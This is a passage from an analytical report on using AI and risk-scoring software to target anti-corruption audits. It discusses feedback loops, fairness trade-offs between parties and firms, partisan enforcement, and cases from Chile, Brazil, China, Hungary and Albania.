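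A loop can exist even when a high proportion of flags are confirmed. Transparency International Ukraine's *auditors assign too few inspections* reports that state auditors found violations in 92% of the tenders they checked. Ivan Lakhtionov, a director at the organisation, notes that the auditors had picked those tenders beforehand, so the figure does not reliably show how common violations are. In the example above, the office that audits only agency A could also report a respectable success rate every year.

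### How buyers in Chile reacted to audits

The people under scrutiny also change their behaviour. Corruption can move to transactions or methods that the system does not check, which is called displacement, and honest officials may make similar changes to avoid trouble.

Gerardino and colleagues used Chile's importance score to measure such a move. They compared public bodies just above the score's cutoffs, which were more likely to face an audit, with those just below. The bodies above the cutoffs had a share of purchases by value that was 6.9 to 8.9 percentage points lower for auctions and 6.1 to 7.7 points higher for direct contracts. This surprised the comptroller's leadership, because the government had been encouraging auctions. Buyers cited emergencies to justify more than half of the increase in direct contracts, a claim that auditors find hard to disprove afterwards.

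Many bodies above the cutoffs had no audit, so the effect of an actual audit was probably larger than these figures. The data are too imprecise to show by how much.

To find out why buyers had moved away from auctions, the researchers asked the comptroller to record every check in further audits covering 105 contracts. Auctions averaged about 51 checks and direct contracts about 19. Auditors found around 4.5 infractions per auction and 1.8 per direct contract, and were twice as likely to recommend a formal investigation of an auction. Most of the difference came from the stage where the buyer chooses a supplier, because an auction has more steps at which the buyer can make a mistake.

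Buyers had good reason to care about minor infractions. In a survey of 213 procurement officers, 73% rated the consequences of being found to have committed one as at least as bad as losing 5% of their salary. They expected reprimands and career damage much more often than criminal penalties.

As a result of the move, small firms, local firms and previous suppliers won more of the contracts, and prices rose by roughly 10% to 15% in a small group of products that the researchers could compare. This is consistent with favouritism, but the study did not measure bribery, and officers who only wanted to avoid paperwork errors would have produced much the same pattern. The effect was about half as large in the second year.

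Human auditors with a checklist caused this distortion, but software could easily do the same. A tender produces a deadline, a list of bidders and a set of scores, each of which can trigger a flag. A direct contract may produce little more than a price and a name. If the software adds up flags without allowing for this difference, tenders will look more suspicious than direct contracts, even though they are the more open way to buy. Gerardino and colleagues suggest checking the same number of steps for both, or auditing direct contracts more often.

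### Hiding the rules

Companies can also evade a rule once they know it. If the software flags single bids, a company can ask a friend to submit a second bid that is sure to lose. U4 imagines a company asking a government's bidding chatbot what to avoid if it wants to win, then writing its bid to fit the answer.

Secrecy is an obvious defence. Chile's comptroller kept its score secret, and the researchers in Punjab did the same with their rule for the red marks. An experiment with 170 students at Paderborn University in Germany suggests that secrecy may have a drawback when a machine does the checking.

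In *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors*, Protte and Mir Djawadi (2025) had each student draw a numbered card in private and report the number. One student per session won a prize of €15 times the reported number, from €15 to €90. Nearly all the cards were 2s, which the students did not know. Before the prize was paid, either a person or a computer ran a check. A higher reported number made a look at the card more likely, and a bigger lie made a reduced prize more likely. Half of the groups knew these rules, while the others knew only that a person or a machine would decide.

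| | Person, known rules | Machine, known rules | Person, hidden rules | Machine, hidden rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the true number | 52.1% | 51.2% | 60.5% | 42.1% |
| Exaggerated, but by less than the maximum | 35.4% | 39.0% | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| Claimed a 6 | 12.5% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 47.4% |

When students knew the rules, whether a machine or a person did the checking made no clear difference. When they didn't know the rules, almost half of those facing the machine claimed a 6, compared with about a fifth of those facing a person. The differences in how many students cheated at all could be due to chance, so the firmer finding is that those who cheated did so by more when a machine checked them under hidden rules.

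Claiming a 6 paid the most on average under the rules. A winner who had drawn a 2 would get €30 for reporting it honestly and an average of €60 for claiming a 6. Few of the students who could have worked this out claimed a 6, so publishing the rules seems to have encouraged restraint even though the rules were lenient.

The participants were students who played once for modest sums, with about 40 in each group. Contractors bid repeatedly and can learn from experience what triggers a check, which the students could not do. The experiment is a reason to doubt that an opaque system deters people more than a familiar auditor does, but it cannot show how corrupt officials would respond.

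### Compared with what?

Agendas drawn up by people have many of the same faults. Chile's comptroller separately classified public bodies as low, medium or high risk, using complaints and poor results in earlier audits. It rated about 38% of them high-risk and audited many of those regardless of their importance score, so one bad audit could help trigger another even without machine learning. Senegal's tax inspectors, by contrast, tended to skip recently audited firms.

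Software could still make things worse by causing offices across a whole country to miss the same schemes. When each office follows its own habits, one team may notice a scheme that another overlooks. However, an office that keeps its rankings and audit counts can later find a skew like the one between agencies A and B, which is much harder to do with an inspector's hunches.

Finding out which is worse would require a comparison over several years. An audit authority could randomly assign some of its offices to work from a list ranked by a model that is retrained each year on the results, while the others chose cases as before with the same number of auditors. Besides counting the corruption each group found, auditors would have to examine a random sample of the contracts each group had passed over, because either group might simply be returning to familiar places. They would use the same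 standard of proof for every contract, without knowing which group it came from. They would have to repeat this every year, since a feedback loop might not show in the first round.

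## How flags fall on parties, ranks and firms

When an office changes which cases it investigates, it also changes who gets investigated. Suppose its software flags 40% of the towns run by party A and 22% of those run by party B. Party A will complain of bias, and the office will reply that party A's towns are more corrupt. Both can have a point, because "fair" has several meanings, and these conflict when one party's towns really are more corrupt.

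### Three fairness tests

Three tests are common. In their formulas, P(flag | A) is the share of party A's towns that have a flag, and any further condition after the bar limits the group to towns that also meet it.

- **Equal flag rates.** The software flags the same share of each party's towns: P(flag | A) = P(flag | B).
- **Equal precision.** A flag is equally likely to be right for either party: P(corrupt | flag, A) = P(corrupt | flag, B).
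- **Equal false positive rates.** An honest town has the same chance of a flag under either party: P(flag | honest, A) = P(flag | honest, B).

In the table below, parties A and B each run 100 towns. Fifty of party A's towns and 20 of party B's are corrupt. The office can audit about 60 towns and may set a different threshold for each party.

| What the office equalises | Party | Corrupt towns flagged | Honest towns flagged | Flag rate | Precision | False positive rate |
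|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | A | 35 | 5 | 40% | 88% | 10% |
| | B | 14 | 8 | 22% | 64% | 10% |
| Flag rate | A | 28 | 3 | 31% | 90% | 6% |
| | B | 16 | 15 | 31% | 52% | 19% |
| Precision | A | 40 | 10 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| | B | 8 | 2 | 10% | 80% | 2.5% |

If false positive rates are equal, honest mayors of both parties are equally likely to be flagged, but party A gets nearly twice as many flags. Equal flag rates remove that difference but make party B's honest mayors three times as likely to be flagged as party A's. With equal precision, a flag is equally likely to be correct for either party, but party A's honest mayors are eight times as likely to be flagged as party B's.

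Better thresholds would not help, because the three quantities are tied together:

false positive rate = flag rate × (1 − precision) ÷ (1 − base rate)

A party's false positive rate is the share of its towns that are wrongly flagged divided by the share that are honest. If two parties have the same flag rate and the same precision, the same share of their towns is wrongly flagged. Their false positive rates can then match only if their base rates match or if there are no wrong flags. Even flawless software would fail the test of equal flag rates, because it would flag only the corrupt towns, 50 of party A's and 20 of party B's.

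To match both precision and false positive rates across the parties, the office would have to set its flag rates in proportion to their shares of honest towns, 50 to 80. It would then flag the more corrupt party less often.

The best-known dispute of this kind comes from American criminal courts. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. According to Odilla, ProPublica found that COMPAS had a disproportionately high false positive rate for Black defendants, wrongly marking them as future criminals.

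The tests also differ in how easy they are to check. Anyone with a list of flags can compare flag rates. Comparing precision requires investigating the flagged towns, and comparing false positive rates also requires knowing how many unflagged towns are honest, which an office can estimate only by auditing some of them.

### Audits of Brazilian municipalities

Ash, Galletta and Giommoni (2025), in *A Machine Learning Approach to Analyze and Support Anticorruption Policy*, calculated that Brazil could detect almost twice as many corrupt municipalities with the same number of audits if it chose municipalities by predicted corruption instead of by lottery. The party results and detailed figures below come from their 2021 working paper. They retrained the model before publication and got slightly different results, so the published figures may not match exactly.

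The features are 797 items from municipal budgets between 2001 and 2012, such as spending on transport and income from property taxes. The labels come from CGU's lottery audits of 1,481 municipalities between 2003 and 2009. A municipality counted as corrupt if the audit report described severe irregularities such as fraud, illegal procurement, favouritism or over-invoicing. The lottery makes it possible to compare parties, because complaints from a party's rivals could not make its municipalities appear in the data more often.

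The model is a gradient-boosted classifier, which combines many decision trees. Each tree sorts municipalities through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether spending on agriculture exceeds a certain amount. Training adds the trees one at a time, each to correct the errors that remain. The model classified 72% of the test cases correctly, whereas calling every municipality honest would have been right 58% of the time. Ordinary linear regression did worse than that.

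Ash and colleagues then simulated a year with 203 audits, the average number in their data. They compared the lottery with a policy of auditing the 203 municipalities with the highest scores, and with a version of this policy that gives all parties the same audit rate.

| | Lottery | Highest scores overall | Highest scores within each party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of audits that find corruption | 46.6% | 85.6% | 83.6% |
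| Corrupt municipalities found in 203 audits | 95 | 174 | 170 |
| Yearly chance of an audit for a corrupt municipality | 3.7% | 6.7% | 6.6% |

To find as many corrupt municipalities as the lottery does, the office would need only about 111 targeted audits.

The 85.6% may be too high because of how Ash and colleagues tested the model. The data contain several budget years for each municipality, but the label covers a mayor's whole term. They split the data at random by municipality and year, so the model could train on a town's 2005 budget and then be tested on its 2006 budget, which has the same label. The working paper says that the gain was statistically identical when all of a town's years were kept together. However, their later online appendix shows much weaker predictions under that stricter split. The model ranks a random corrupt municipality above a random honest one 63% of the time,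 compared with 78% in the working paper's main test and 50% for guessing.

If the scores of corrupt and honest municipalities follow bell curves of equal width, a rough calculation from the 63% figure suggests that around 70% of targeted audits would find corruption, which is still far better than the lottery.

### Ranking within each party

The lottery gives all mayors in the same state the same chance of an audit, regardless of party or honesty. Targeting by score makes that chance differ by party, even though the model uses no party data. Parties run different kinds of municipalities with different budgets, so their scores differ.

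Ash and colleagues equalised the rates by changing how the office uses the model's scores, without changing the model itself. They ranked municipalities separately for each of the five largest parties (PT, PMDB, PSDB, PTB and DEM) and took the same share from the top of each ranking. With an audit rate of 3.65%, a party that runs 1,000 municipalities would get about 37 audits and a party that runs 400 would get about 15. Each municipality is compared only with others run by the same party, so a score high enough for an audit in one party may be too low in another.

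Compared with the single ranking, this rule reduced audits of municipalities run by PTB and DEM and increased audits of those run by PMDB. The lottery audits suggest that the increase for PMDB partly corrected an error, because the model had understated the risk there. But PTB got fewer audits even though those audits found a relatively high rate of corruption in its municipalities.

In Brazil, equalising across parties reduced the share of audits that found corruption by only two percentage points, or about four municipalities a year, and the difference could be due to chance. The drop was probably small because each party had enough high-scoring municipalities to fill its quota. In the example with parties A and B, where corruption differs much more between the parties, moving from equal false positive rates to equal flag rates reduces the number of corrupt towns found from 49 to 44 out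 of 62 audits.

According to a footnote in the working paper, if the office audited the municipalities with the lowest scores, it would find corruption in only about 3% of them, or roughly six in 203 audits. An office could audit every party at the same rate and still treat them very differently, by choosing one party's municipalities from the top of its list and another's from the bottom. Comparing the share of each party's audits that found corruption would probably reveal this, though comparing audit rates would not.

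### Should every party face the same audit rate?

The case for equal rates rests partly on trust. An audit takes up weeks of a town hall's time and casts suspicion on the mayor, and an opposition party has no reason to believe a government model that sends most of the auditors to its towns. The party can check from a public list whether the rates are equal, without seeing the model or judging who is corrupt.

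Estimates of how corrupt each party is may also be wrong. *Can Politicians Police Themselves?*, which uses a natural experiment in Brazil's state audit courts, reports that auditors whom elected officials had appointed under few constraints punished lawbreaking politicians less often than independent bureaucrats did, particularly politicians of their own party. Records from such auditors would make the parties that appoint them look cleaner than they are. CGU is a different body and chose its municipalities by lottery, but a lottery does not prevent auditors from being lenient once they arrive.

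The case against equal rates across parties starts with the harm to residents. If one party's towns are more corrupt, equal rates give a corrupt mayor of that party a better chance of escaping an audit, and residents lose money that should have paid for clinics and schools. Honest mayors of the cleaner party also face more audits. On this view, two mayors with the same evidence against them should face the same risk of an audit, even if that means the parties are audited at different rates.

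It is also hard to decide which party an audit should count towards. CGU's auditors examine federal money from the previous three or four years, and Brazil elects mayors every four years, so an audit soon after an election may count towards the new mayor's party but cover money that a rival spent. Small parties are difficult to assess too, because at an audit rate of 3.65% a party needs about 27 municipalities to average one audit a year.

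Equal rates seem worth having when their drawbacks are as small as they were in this simulation, because they make it harder to choose targets in a biased way and easier to notice when someone does. They are much harder to justify when parties differ as much as A and B do, provided the evidence of that difference comes from random audits by auditors whom both parties trust.

### Party membership in a personal score

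In the municipal model, party matters only when the office draws up its lists. MARA, the tool for scoring civil servants, used party membership to calculate the score, and current and former members tended to score higher. Odilla lists the political facts that MARA's developer considered, including how long someone had belonged to a party, which party, why the membership had ended, and whether the person had run for office or donated to a campaign.

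Two civil servants with identical careers could therefore get different scores because one had joined a party, which is legal. Suppose membership had a weight of 0.5 in MARA's formula. That would multiply the odds of the "corrupt" label by about 1.65, so an official who would otherwise score 45% would score 57%. With a threshold of 50%, only the party member would get a flag.

Party membership may be a useful predictor of corruption, since parties help their members into posts that control money. But MARA was trained to predict expulsion from the civil service, and party members may also be expelled more often because they attract more complaints or lose their protectors when the government changes. The data can't separate these explanations. The party records also had faults, because the electoral court did not update them often.

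Dropping party membership from the inputs would stop the model from penalising it directly, but differences between parties could remain, as they did in the municipal model. Laranjômetro, the Brazilian tool for finding sham women candidates, did not use race as an input, yet it selected Black women more often than their actual share of sham candidates would justify. It also selected too many women who were young, poor, less educated or from the northeast.

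Its developers explained that sham candidates were more likely to fit this profile, but that the model exaggerated the difference by over-applying the label to anyone who resembled them. They tried to reduce the exaggeration by weighting candidates differently in the training sample. They also published the problem, which Odilla found no other team in the study had done.

### Clerks and senior officials

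MARA's first version focused on units with many past expulsions, such as the social security institute. Odilla reports that having held certain positions of trust also raised an official's risk score, but having held the very top positions did not. The most senior officials may be more honest, or they may be better at avoiding punishment, which Odilla describes as common among people in power.

Uneven punishment can distort both a model's risk scores and the test of whether those scores are fair. Suppose an agency has 10,000 clerks and 10,000 managers, and 200 in each group are corrupt. It has expelled 100 of the corrupt clerks but only 20 of the corrupt managers, so its records show 1% of clerks and 0.2% of managers as corrupt. A model that fits these records well will rate clerks as five times as risky as managers, although the true rates are equal. A test against the same records will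 then find the model accurate for both groups.

A person involved in creating MARA told Odilla that newer methods could treat unpunished officials as unknown instead of honest. This approach, called positive-unlabelled learning, would be an improvement, but its simplest versions assume that known offenders are typical of all offenders. If managers escape punishment more often than clerks, that assumption is false, and these versions would still underestimate managers' risk of corruption.

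### What the developers thought about fairness

According to Odilla's interviews, MARA's developers did not discuss unfairness when they designed it. Its creator held weekly meetings with CGU staff and checked some findings with professors at the University of Brasília, but most of those involved had a background in computing or engineering and focused on statistical problems.

Across the agencies, developers said that bias occasionally came up, but mostly in informal conversation, and no agency had given them guidelines for dealing with it. Many were not very worried because their tools support inspectors and do not make decisions. This is weak reassurance, since inspectors can examine only the cases they open, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which concerned welfare enforcement, human checks did not protect the families whom the model had wrongly flagged.

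Odilla's evidence comes from 12 interviews and five informal conversations between 2021 and 2023, several years after CGU staff built MARA and the contract-risk model. The interviews were mainly about how people develop such tools, and fairness emerged as a theme. They are good evidence that these teams had no procedure for checking fairness, but weaker evidence of how large the resulting errors were, because measuring those requires access to the models.

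### New firms with poor owners

Lima and Andrade had such access. Odilla reports that they tested tools for scoring public contracts at CGU and at two bodies in the northeastern state of Paraíba, the prosecution service and the court of accounts. The tools gave higher risk scores to new companies, particularly those whose owners received or had once received Bolsa Família, a cash benefit for poor families. Lima and Andrade judged these scores unfair.

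Auditors have a reason to look at companies whose owners have received welfare benefits. Someone who wants to hide behind a shell company may register it in the name of a poor person, who signs the papers for a small payment. A new company with no staff and an owner on benefits fits that pattern when it wins a large contract. But so does a cleaning business started by someone who has just left a low-paid job, and having once received a benefit is not evidence of how the owner runs the company.

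In CGU's contract-risk model, estimated risk was also higher for companies with few employees and for those whose partners had low salaries. Campaign donations raised the estimated risk too, but only by 1.42% for every 100,000 reais. A company that had donated a million reais would have an estimated risk about 15% higher than an otherwise identical company that had donated nothing.

The past sanctions behind these patterns may have fallen more heavily on small companies. A small supplier that runs out of cash and delivers late may be banned from bidding, while a large one can borrow or hire a lawyer to contest the penalty. If so, a model trained on bans will partly measure how well a company can withstand financial or legal trouble.

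Lima and Andrade tried several technical corrections and found that the more effective models tended to be less fair. Odilla notes that reducing unfairness may also make a model worse at finding risky contracts. The size of this trade-off is difficult to judge because Lima and Andrade did not disclose the tools' inputs and outputs, which the agencies treat as confidential.

### What a false flag costs

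Nobody appears to have measured how much a wrong corruption flag harms the person or company flagged. The harm depends mostly on what officials do with the flag, and some of the most damaging uses may leave no record.

A high score could block someone's appointment to a senior government post, although there is no evidence that one ever has. The CGU unit that developed MARA also checked candidates' backgrounds before the government nominated them. At the false positive rate in MARA's own test, about one in five, a shortlist of five honest candidates would have a two-in-three chance of including at least one with a flag. A minister who can easily choose someone else has little reason to find out whether the flag is right, and the rejected candidate may never know why they were passed over.

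CGU's practice of keeping scores out of written reports protected people from gossip, but it also left them with nothing to contest. Another interviewee told Odilla that units handling such tools are not always used to openness. The scores may also be hard to explain fully. In the municipal model, Ash and colleagues found that only 55 of 454 budget items consistently raised or consistently lowered the predicted risk. For most of the others, higher spending could raise the score in one municipality and lower it in another, so a mayor who asked what was wrong with the budget might not get a useful answer.

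A flag may harm a company well before any sanction. An audit can delay payment, and cautious buyers may avoid suppliers that make an audit more likely. A firm with six employees and one public contract may be unable to pay wages if its money arrives a few months late, while a large contractor can wait. If new firms get more wrong flags, some will stop bidding, which leaves more of the market to established suppliers, including any that won their position corruptly.

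A mistaken flag is harder to undo once it is public. Laranjômetro's creators gave reporters a list of flagged candidates, and an honest candidate on it might have to explain to a journalist that her campaign was real. They acknowledged that the tool could cause problems for vulnerable women who had done nothing wrong. An audit made public shortly before an election could do similar damage to a mayor, even if the auditors later found nothing.

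Wrong flags can also cause problems for a government. According to Odilla, many Chinese counties and cities have stopped using Zero Trust, a system that analysed officials' job performance, personal characteristics and assets. The reported reasons were concern about false positives and doubts that it could reliably detect certain kinds of corruption.

None of the three fairness tests measures these costs. Software that wrongly flags 10% of honest small firms and 10% of honest large ones has equal false positive rates, even if the large firms lose a week of an accountant's time and some of the small ones close.

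## Where political control enters an automated system

An office could pursue only one party even if its software passed all three fairness tests, because the tests cover who is flagged, and officials decide afterwards which flags to act on. Those officials usually answer to a government with allies and opponents, and such ties affected enforcement long before anyone used software for it.

### Partisan enforcement without software

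Researchers looking for political favouritism can study the cases prosecutors brought but not the ones they chose not to bring. If prosecutors charge 20 opposition politicians and five from the governing party, researchers can't tell from the totals whether the prosecutors are biased or the opposition is more corrupt.

Two studies of American federal prosecutors therefore test for other signs of bias. The president appoints a chief prosecutor, the U.S. attorney, in each of 94 districts. Many U.S. attorneys hope to become judges or hold another public post, and they are likely to need their party's support.

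Gordon (2009), in *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions*, used sentence lengths to test for partisan bias. A prosecutor eager to charge opponents will accept weaker cases against them than against allies, and weaker cases lead to shorter sentences on average. Shorter sentences for opponents therefore suggest bias against them. According to Good Authority, a political science site, Gordon compared two-year periods under Bill Clinton and George W. Bush and found that defendants from the opposing party received shorter sentences under both presidents. Defendants with a known party were disproportionately Democrats in both periods, so Gordon suspects that the sentences understate the bias under Bush and overstate it under Clinton.

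In *Tipping the Scales?*, Nyhan and Rehavi (2018) studied the timing of charges in federal cases about state and local corruption from 1993 to 2008, using records of 489 defendants whom they linked to a party. Of the opposition defendants charged within 24 weeks of an election, 70% were charged before the vote, compared with 55% of defendants from the president's party. Prosecutors took a median of 15 weeks to charge opposition defendants and 45 weeks to charge those from the president's party.

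The opposition's share of new defendants also fell abruptly at Election Day, by an estimated 50 percentage points or so, though the margin of error runs from 8 to 92. There was no such drop among defendants without party ties, or at made-up election dates in years without elections. Assistant prosecutors who leaned towards charging opponents before elections were more likely to become U.S. attorneys later, which is consistent with ambition playing a part.

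Nyhan and Rehavi also found that the president's allies received longer sentences, but unlike Gordon, they think this was because prosecutors offered allies worse plea deals to avoid any appearance of favouritism. The gap between the parties disappeared after the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *United States v. Booker* gave judges more freedom over sentences. If the allies had committed worse crimes, judges would have had good reason to keep sentencing them more harshly.

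This is a strong objection to Gordon's reading of the sentences. The two groups also faced charges of similar severity and had similar chances of conviction. However, prosecutors charged opponents with 51% more counts and obtained guilty pleas on only 22% more. Neither study can rule out that prosecutors protected some allies by never charging them.

The timing result matters for automated enforcement because accurate flags would not prevent this kind of favouritism. Software might correctly flag a politician from each party on the same day in spring, and a prosecutor could still charge the opponent in October, before the election, and the ally in December, after it.

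*Politicised Enforcement in China* (Sun, 2021) examines the enforcement of land law, which is separate from the anti-corruption campaign, in 30 provinces from 1999 to 2013. It finds weaker enforcement where provincial officials had closer ties to central party leaders, a pattern that persisted after the government centralised the enforcement agency. These correlations cannot show that a patron asked for leniency in any particular case, but they give reason to doubt that moving a decision, or a computer system, from a county to the capital will remove political influence.

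### Two chances multiplied together

For cases that begin with a flag, the chance that officials investigate a corrupt person is the product of two other chances:

P(investigated | corrupt) = P(flag | corrupt) × P(opened | flag, corrupt)

Political control can enter through the software and its data, or through the officials who read the flags. In a hypothetical country, officials investigate 2% of the government's corrupt allies and 10% of its corrupt opponents. The government then introduces the same automated checks for everyone. The software flags 80% of the corrupt people in both groups, but officials investigate only 10% of the flagged allies and 50% of the flagged opponents. Flags therefore lead to investigations of 8% of corrupt allies and 40% of corrupt opponents, the same five-to-one ratio as before.

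| | Corrupt allies | Corrupt opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of investigation before screening | 2% | 10% |
| Chance of a flag | 80% | 80% |
| Chance that officials open a flag | 10% | 50% |
| Chance of investigation after screening | 8% | 40% |

Corrupt opponents are still five times as likely as corrupt allies to face an investigation, and the gap has grown from 8 percentage points to 32. The government could truthfully announce that it now investigates four times as many of its own corrupt allies as before. Residents may well be better off, because officials now investigate far more corruption on both sides. But an ally deciding whether to take a bribe still has a 92% chance of escaping investigation.

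The effect on honest people is worse. Suppose the software wrongly flags 20% of them, roughly MARA's rate in its own test, and officials follow up those flags at the same rates. They would investigate 2% of honest allies and 10% of honest opponents. An honest opponent would then be more likely to be investigated than a corrupt ally, whose chance is 8%.

Screening would help much more if the original bias were in the search for evidence. Suppose officials investigated half of their leads on each group but had leads on only 4% of corrupt allies and 20% of corrupt opponents, because they rarely looked into allies. The investigation rates before screening would again be 2% and 10%. Software that supplied leads on 80% of both groups would raise both rates to 40%, eliminating the favouritism. Two countries with the same initial investigation rates could therefore get opposite results from the same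 software.

### From the database to the off switch

Köbis, Starke and Rahwan (2022) warn in *The Promise and Perils of using Artificial Intelligence to fight Corruption* that governments run most AI anti-corruption tools and have interests of their own, including staying in office. Where the rule of law is weak, a government could use the software to find its critics' offences more efficiently. They also point out that automation may protect against politics, because an algorithm has no career or bank account to protect and officials cannot tamper with a process that has no human in it. Their article argues that governments could misuse these tools but does not measure how often they do.

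Processes with no human involvement are also rare, because someone has to choose the data. If the software cannot match family records with the company register, it will miss a political ally who takes bribes through a nephew's company. Suppose this gap cuts the flag rate for corrupt allies from 80% to 20%, while the rate for corrupt opponents stays at 80%. If officials investigate half of all flags regardless of party, they will investigate 10% of corrupt allies and 40% of corrupt opponents. A line in a data-sharing agreement might have caused this difference, even though every official who handled a flag acted fairly.

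Thresholds allow similar interference, and changing one looks like routine maintenance. A ministry that has just bought supplies from a friendly firm under emergency rules could ask for a higher threshold for emergency contracts, arguing plausibly that they produce too many false alarms. The new threshold would apply to every party, but only the governing party signs that ministry's contracts. An office can also leave the threshold unchanged and pick the allies it audits from the bottom of the risk ranking, where only about 3% of municipalities were corrupt in the Brazilian simulation.

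An official who sees a flag early can warn the person flagged, who then has time to fix the paperwork or move the money. The same official could leak an opponent's flag to a newspaper before anyone has checked it.

If officials can close a flag without giving a reason, they can also leave it unresolved indefinitely. Sun, drawing on earlier work by Holland, notes that leniency makes a useful political favour because the patron can withdraw it. An unexamined flag would work well as such a favour, because a mayor who knows that it exists, and that the governor has chosen not to investigate it, has a strong reason to remain loyal. Software that flags thousands of officials could therefore increase a leader's power over allies even if nobody investigates them.

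Finally, a government can control whether the system keeps running. It can end monitoring openly, but it can also cut the budget or stop sending data, which attracts less attention.

### Why counties dropped Zero Trust

Many Chinese counties and cities reportedly stopped using the anti-corruption AI system Zero Trust because of false positives and doubts about its reliability. Chen's 2019 South China Morning Post report, *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, instead attributes the decision to resistance from officials.

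The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's internal control bodies developed the system together. It could draw on more than 150 protected government databases to map officials' relationships and look for events such as a jump in savings or a relative's bid for a public contract. It then calculated the chance that the event was corrupt and alerted the authorities if that chance passed a set threshold.

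A computer scientist on the project told Chen that a superior could then contact the official and perhaps prevent bigger mistakes. This might be a humane way to treat someone who has just begun to go wrong, but it also let the superior decide who got a friendly talk. A superior involved in the misconduct would also have learned that it had been detected. The system caught 8,721 officials for misconduct such as embezzlement and nepotism, and most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment.

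Politics also affected who came under scrutiny. The pilot covered 30 counties and cities in relatively poor regions far from the centres of power. One researcher said the aim was to avoid large-scale resistance among bureaucrats, especially the most powerful. Local officials still didn't want to hand over their data, though a party disciplinary official in Xiushui county said they usually complied "with a bit of pressure". Some questioned whether any law allowed a machine to search sensitive databases.

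Chen names three places in Hunan province that had shut the system down. A disciplinary official in Ningxiang, also in Hunan, said his agency was one of the few still using it and was under enormous pressure. U4's *Unlocking AI’s potential in anti-corruption* (2025) reports that China ended the programme to avoid resistance from bureaucrats. According to Chen, the pilot was kept small and remote for that reason, which may also have contributed to the closures.

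Neither explanation has good evidence. The account of resistance comes largely from the system's own researchers, who would prefer to think that it worked too well. One of them said the system was usually right but poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions. The local governments that shut it down did not respond to Chen's questions.

The 8,721 officials caught in the pilot are not evidence of unusual efficiency. By Chen's figures, the pilot covered about 1% of the country's administrative area, while China disciplined more than 1.4 million party members and government employees after 2012. One per cent of that total would be about 14,000 people. The comparison is crude, since poor and remote counties may have fewer officials and the system may not have run everywhere for the whole period.

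Both explanations could be true. False flags would have given officials who feared correct ones a convenient reason to complain, and honest officials had good reason to object to a system that searched their families' purchases and could not show how it reached its results. Determining which mattered more would require comparing error rates between counties that kept the system and counties that dropped it. If the rates were similar, accuracy would be a poor explanation for the closures.

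*AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that the party's top discipline body supported wider use of AI in January 2026 and stressed that the use of technology should be regulated and based on law.

### Hungary's Integrity Authority before and after Orbán

Hungary set up its Integrity Authority in 2022 to meet EU conditions for releasing blocked funds. In a Financial Times interview recounted in Mediafax's *Anticorupție cu Inteligența artificială*, the authority's head, Ferenc Biró, said it had built an AI and machine learning system that could monitor the country's economic transactions in real time. He also said that Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's government had refused to cooperate, and that this had severely limited the authority's effectiveness. Cochino's (2026) *Inteligența Artificială, folosită pentru a lua urma presupusei corupții* also reports an allegation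 of ministerial pressure to stop inspections, along with denials.

Péter Magyar's government took office in May 2026 after promising to end corruption. The authority then began using its system to trace public money that may have gone to Orbán's network during his 16 years in power. In June the government was planning to give the authority more powers, create a separate agency to recover assets, and join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which can pursue fraud involving EU money.

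There is a strong case for looking first at the former government's contracts. Cochino reports that firms belonging to 13 Orbán associates received 14% of the money spent through public tenders. Biró believes much of the missing money is abroad, so delay would help anyone trying to hide it. The people who controlled public contracts for 16 years had the most opportunity to abuse them, so even a neutral search of old contracts would probably produce more flags on the former government's side than on the opposition's.

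If the old government left more flags unopened on its allies than on its opponents, a fair search by a new government would look even more one-sided. In the earlier example, with 1,000 corrupt people in each group, officials would have left 720 flags on allies and 400 on opponents unopened. If the new government opened all of these flags, about 64% of the new cases would concern the previous government's allies, even though the decision to open them was unbiased.

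The size of the problem is much less certain. Biró himself estimates that €160 billion may have gone improperly to Orbán's circle, but the authority had not calculated the total. He also estimates that up to 15% of government spending may have gone astray in 2025, compared with 2% or 3% when Orbán took power in 2010. *Megszólalt az Integritás Hatóság elnöke* (Galgóczy, 2026) reports a separate estimate of up to €3.5 billion for EU money alone.

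Biró has also said publicly where he expects to find guilt. Galgóczy reports that Biró wants investigators to look in Orbán's inner circle. *Hungria quer investigar antigos aliados de Orbán por milhares de milhões* (Laranjeira, 2026) quotes him as saying that senior politicians can, and very likely should, face prosecution. Gergely Gulyás, Orbán's former chief of staff, accused the new government of using a few suspicious cases to stigmatise a whole political side and said his party did not support a witch hunt. Biró replied that there was no witch hunt and that the government respected the presumption of innocence.

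A search that starts from a list of Orbán's associates can find real crimes, but it will miss the same conduct by anyone not on the list, including people who changed sides early enough to stay off it. Running the same rules on every contract would reduce that risk. It is hard to know whether the authority does this because, as tportal notes, Biró has not explained exactly how it uses AI in the search.

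The contracts that Magyar's government signs will be a harder test of neutrality. Biró warned in August that spending large sums of new EU money would itself create a corruption risk (Urfi, 2026, *Az Integritás Hatóság vezetője szerint vigyázni kell*). If his system flags a current minister's friend, the government that promised him more powers will have a reason to dislike the result.

### Diella and the agency behind it

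In 2025 Albania gave the title of minister to Diella, software meant to reduce corruption in public procurement. Diella began as a chatbot on e-Albania, the country's public services portal. There is little evidence that it awards contracts, despite its title. In October 2025 U4 described the full extent of its powers as unknown, and it was even less clear who would answer for its mistakes. No public legal text appears to authorise it to choose a winning bidder. Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, count Albania among the governments that use AI for narrow administrative functions.

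The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) develops and hosts Diella, so people there can influence what the software does regardless of its formal powers. In December 2025, Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors (SPAK) acted against eight people in a case about AKSHI's tenders. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that the agency's director and deputy director were placed under house arrest.

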